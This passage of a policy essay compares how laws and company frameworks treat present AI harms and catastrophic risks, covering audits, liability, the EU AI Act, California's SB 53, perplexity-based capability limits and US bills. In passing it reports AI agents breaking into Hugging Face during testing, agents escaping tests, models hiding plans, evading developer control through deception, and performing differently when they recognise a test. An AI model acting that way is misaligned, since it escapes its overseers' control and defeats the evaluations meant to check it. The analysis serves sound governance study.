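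*Nature and the machines* accuses Nature of ignoring the consequences of being wrong. Governments that prepare for a catastrophe that was never going to happen waste money and perhaps delay useful technology, but if they fail to prepare for one that does happen, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Nature's editorial had called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that passage.

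The asymmetry is real, but harm to a single person can also be irreversible, as when a teenager dies. The argument also gives no basis for deciding how much to spend. Without estimates of how likely a disaster is and how much preparation would help, it would justify preparing for almost any disaster imaginable.

Evidence that attention to present harms crowds out attention to catastrophic risks is as weak as evidence for the reverse. In 2024 Newsom signed the bills about visible harms and vetoed the one about catastrophe, which fits this pattern. But his stated reasons for the veto were that the bill might burden companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. The count of 28 papers on catastrophic risk also fits, though safety researchers often publish outside conferences. Hoes and Gilardi's main result concerns how extinction headlines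 affect worry about present harms, and headlines about present harms could affect worry about extinction differently.

### Measures that serve both aims

The two camps would have less to argue about if the same measures reduced both kinds of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identifies overlaps in the technical work. Ethics researchers want transparent decisions, while safety researchers want to interpret what happens inside a model. Both want people to be able to supervise complex systems reliably.

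Research on large risks can also help people harmed now, but it doesn't meet all their needs. A method that reveals which information a model relies on might expose both a benefits system that penalises foreigners and an AI agent that is hiding its plans. But someone who is refused benefits mainly needs a reason she can understand and an official who can change the decision.

Independent audits are a stronger candidate. One law could give outside auditors access to AI systems and their records, protect the auditors from retaliation and require companies to publish the findings. That would help researchers who want to test a hiring tool job by job and those who want to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The first test needs data about applicants and the second needs security experts, so an audit office would still have to decide whom to hire.

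Incident reporting can also cover both current harms and catastrophic risks. If companies had to report wrongful refusals as well as agents that escaped from a test, an agency could notice that several incidents had the same cause. Near-miss reports are especially valuable for catastrophic risks, because there are no past catastrophes to learn from. But reports will not reveal harms that nobody notices, or a disaster that happens without a smaller one first.

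Liability, which makes those responsible pay for the harm they cause, gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. It works best for harms of middling size. A person with a small loss may not sue, for the reasons Smuha gives, and a very large loss may exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth £10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

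0.01 × £1 trillion = £10 billion a year,

but the company can lose at most £10 billion, so its own expected loss is only £100 million. Liability gives it a hundredth of the reason for caution that it ought to have. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could cover such a loss, and in the case of extinction there would be nobody left to claim.

Sometimes reducing one harm makes another worse. Silva cites studies which found that filters meant to stop language models from producing toxic text harm speakers of African American English in particular. Tightening such a filter may protect most users but harm a group that already faces discrimination, so developers need to test for this before deciding.

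The conflict is more often over staff, money and the wording of laws. A law that applies only to the most powerful models would do nothing about the Brazilian pension app or the pymetrics classifiers, and a law on automated benefits decisions would not stop an AI company from running dangerous experiments. A legislature can pass both, but it may have time to draft only one properly in a given year.

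If the state wrongly refused someone a pension, it owes them that money, so repayment should not have to compete with work on large risks for funding. The choice is harder for money that nobody yet has a claim to, such as a new research grant. A funder who cares about both present harms and large risks could first pay for audit powers that help with both, but would eventually have to decide whether the next inspector should know more about employment law or cyberattacks.

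## How laws and company policies draw the line

Laws and company policies already impose different duties depending on the scale of the harm. Rules about very large harms mostly apply to the most capable AI models, whatever people use them for, while rules about harm to individuals and groups mostly apply to particular uses, such as hiring, or to injuries that somebody can prove. Often, neither kind of rule covers harm that builds up slowly from lawful uses.

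### Systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a category of "systemic risk" for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The definition, which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, quote in full, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".
- It has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".
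- It can spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure, considering, among other things, whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But a hiring classifier like pymetrics's could never qualify, however many employers used it, because it performs only one task.

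A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that systemic risks "should be understood to increase with model capabilities and model reach". European legislators accepted much of the argument that greater capability brings larger harms, but they gave equal weight to reach. The recital records their view in 2024, and the incident data collected since then neither confirm nor refute it.

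Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. It lists features that make a risk more clearly systemic, such as growing with capability or reach, spreading quickly, setting off further harms and being hard to reverse. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. Uuk and colleagues found 13 categories of systemic risk in 86 academic papers, including discrimination, economic disruption and concentration of power. Those three aren't among the four in the code, so developers have more freedom to decide that these risks don't apply.

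### How many deaths make a catastrophe

American states have been more willing to set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to align with California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

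| Law or policy | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (first version, 2023) | Thousands of deaths, given as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, given as an example |
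| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Severe" harm, with no number | No figure |

The company policies change often. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since 2023, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies' thresholds for harm are far higher than the states'. An AI-assisted attack that killed 400 people would count as catastrophic under California law but would fall short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. OpenAI still has to address the risk of such an attack, because the framework it publishes under SB 53 must cover catastrophic risk as California defines it.

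California's two figures equate one casualty with $20 million of damage. That is much closer to the values US regulators use than the $100,000 per death implied by the top level of the scale in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey. The law counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

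California's threshold applies to harm from "one incident", so if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, they would not meet it, because each would be a separate incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from 2026, has no single-incident requirement. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" also doesn't require that anyone has been hurt, so near misses could count. But it omits cases where a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, which the state laws include.

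SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, so the wording of these frameworks now has legal consequences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company could probably skip those steps without violating its framework. The fine is also small. These duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of what any of them takes in each year.

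### Rules for individual and group harm

The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. The list applies regardless of how capable a system is. A European pension office that used software like Brazil's would have duties about data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, even if the software's design were decades old. The list also includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so it covers more than harms to individuals. The duties for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

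Discrimination law protects groups, and it can apply even when no victim comes forward. In 2008 the EU's highest court heard a case against Feryn, a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued without naming a rejected applicant, and the court held that the statement was direct discrimination. Feryn's director had announced his policy, but an equality body that suspects a hiring algorithm of discrimination has to get the data first. The applicants suing Workday face the same problem.

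Laws on companion chatbots are narrower. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. Companies must also send users they know are children a reminder, at least every three hours, to take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which could reveal a pattern that a single lawsuit would not.

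Product liability covers some of the same deaths. A revised EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone harmed by a defective AI system won't need to prove that the developer was careless, and courts can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It would therefore help the parents of a teenager who died after using a defective chatbot, but not someone in de Brito's position.

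### Lawful systems with cumulative effects

None of these rules would clearly apply if three popular AI assistants all began recommending the same few brands. No customer would be deceived and no assistant would be defective, but users might gradually stop seeing small shops. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, is concerned with such effects. Recommendations, rankings and nudges are usually lawful, and each has little influence, but over millions of repetitions they can shape what people buy and believe. They can even act like a trade barrier if people's software never shows them foreign companies' products.

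EU rules are hard to apply to AI's influence on people's behaviour because they depend on an identifiable incident with a clear cause. Someone would have to show which company's system changed that behaviour, and by how much, when several systems and many other influences were involved. It is also hard to say when influence becomes harm, since advertising and shop windows influence people too.

Kommerskollegium calls this a "blind spot", which is slightly too strong. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must already assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from legal content and from their recommendation systems. This may be why Kommerskollegium proposes stronger enforcement and better data access and risk-assessment tools rather than a new law.

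Enforcement would not address every harm. The Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms one at a time, so ten platforms could each truthfully report a small effect while their combined effect was large. No regulator has a duty to decide whether a profession is harmed when it stops training beginners because of AI.

### Remedies borrowed from environmental law

Smuha looked for remedies in environmental law because lawmakers there had already faced the same difficulties. Pollution can take years to do visible damage, and each release may be harmless alone. European law therefore lets the public take part before a project begins, funds an agency to monitor the environment, and lets people bring challenges without showing that they were harmed.

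When she wrote in 2021, the AI Act was only a proposal, and she found that it did little of this. It gave nobody a right to complain to a regulator, and its ban on manipulative AI covered only "physical or psychological harm" to a person. The final Act goes further, but only part of the way:

| Smuha's remedy | What environmental law has | What the final AI Act has |
|---|---|---|
| Public impact assessment | Assessment before major projects, with public comment | Partly adopted: public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems |
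| Independent monitoring | The European Environment Agency | Not adopted: authorities check compliance and serious incidents, but no agency tracks effects on society |
| A right to sue without showing personal harm | Challenges to decisions that broke environmental law | Partly adopted: anyone can complain to a regulator, and approved consumer groups can sue companies |

The impact assessments are weaker than Smuha wanted. Public bodies have to register a summary of their findings, but the public has no right to comment before the system goes into use. The assessments cover fundamental rights, but she also wanted them to cover democracy and the rule of law.

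The right to complain is an improvement because even a journalist who has never claimed a benefit can report a faulty benefits system. But the regulator decides what to do about the complaint. Consumer groups can ask a court to stop a company from breaking the Act without proving that any customer lost money. These court actions do not cover most decisions by the state, where Smuha's concern about the rule of law is strongest.

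A broader right to sue might let campaigners or business rivals delay useful systems with weak cases. Courts could limit this by hearing only cases brought by established organisations, as some European countries do in environmental law. Monitoring is also difficult, because the rule of law is harder to measure than nitrogen dioxide. Smuha suggests dividing such interests into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index does. An index could show that courts had become slower or less trusted, but not whether AI was the cause.

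### What a capability trigger catches and misses

The main advantage of basing duties on a model's capabilities is that they can apply before anyone is hurt. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy therefore required stronger safeguards.

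Even so, the decision came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. Duties that begin just before release come too late to prevent harm that starts inside the company, so some have to begin earlier, when a company first runs a model on its own computers.

The trigger also depends on measuring capability correctly. The AI Act and SB 53 both use the amount of computing in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations respectively. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such rules assume progress comes from ever-larger training runs, when companies were increasingly getting it by letting models reason for longer before answering. Testing models directly avoids that assumption, but *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform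 for the test". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low score may reveal very little about its capability.

Better measurement would still leave out harms that come from how a model is used. Suppose a law applies only to models that score above 150 on some test. One model scores 155, and 1,000 researchers use it. Another scores 145 and decides benefit claims for 50 million people, with an error rate of 1%. The law covers only the first model, although the second makes 500,000 wrong decisions. The Dutch risk model would have scored far below any such threshold, and a test score would not have reflected the reach that made Grok's image tool so harmful.

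A system's capability is a reasonable trigger for duties about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, because what the system can do limits the harm. A list of uses works better for wrongful refusals and biased hiring, and the number of users works better for influence on public debate. The EU has some version of all three triggers, but the American laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) rely mostly on capability.

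### OpenAI and Anthropic on agreed limits

In November and December 2026, two leading developers discussed using capability to set a limit that every company would observe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats that ability as the source of most of what models can do, and publishes OpenAI's own figures. Companies would adopt common limits and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

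Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If it always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better. Researchers often use "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, which measures the same thing.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get. They wrote that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They also argued that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not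 say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A limit on loss would have treated them alike because their losses were roughly the same, even though their capability scores were 127 and 149.

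The limit could also lead companies that reach it to put their effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Or they could use the wait to find better training methods, and then make a larger jump in capability when the limit loosened.

Comparing companies is difficult too, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, partly because they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 8, while another's divides it into 1,500 shorter pieces and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks twice as good. But the probability each gives to the whole passage is

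(1/8)¹⁰⁰⁰ = (1/4)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 1/2³⁰⁰⁰,

so they predict it equally well. Companies could solve this by reporting loss per character on the same text, provided that none of them had trained on it.

Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power, because it reflects progress that comes from using computers more efficiently. Kaplan's objections show that perplexity can't be the only measure, and Pachocki's proposal had allowed for others. Neither company's figures include how many people use a model or for what. An agreement based on these figures might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but would have little effect on harms that depend on how many people use a model.

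### Three bills in Congress

Voluntary limits would matter less if governments could impose limits themselves. Over the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills passed committees of the US House of Representatives, but as of September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI as of early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

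Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, which would address the weakness exposed by the Hugging Face break-in. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which could help individuals. A federal agency could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the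 three with sponsors from both parties, although only one sponsor is a Republican.

Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. A fixed numerical limit in the Act would probably be out of date before it applied, which is a good reason to let a regulator set and revise such limits.
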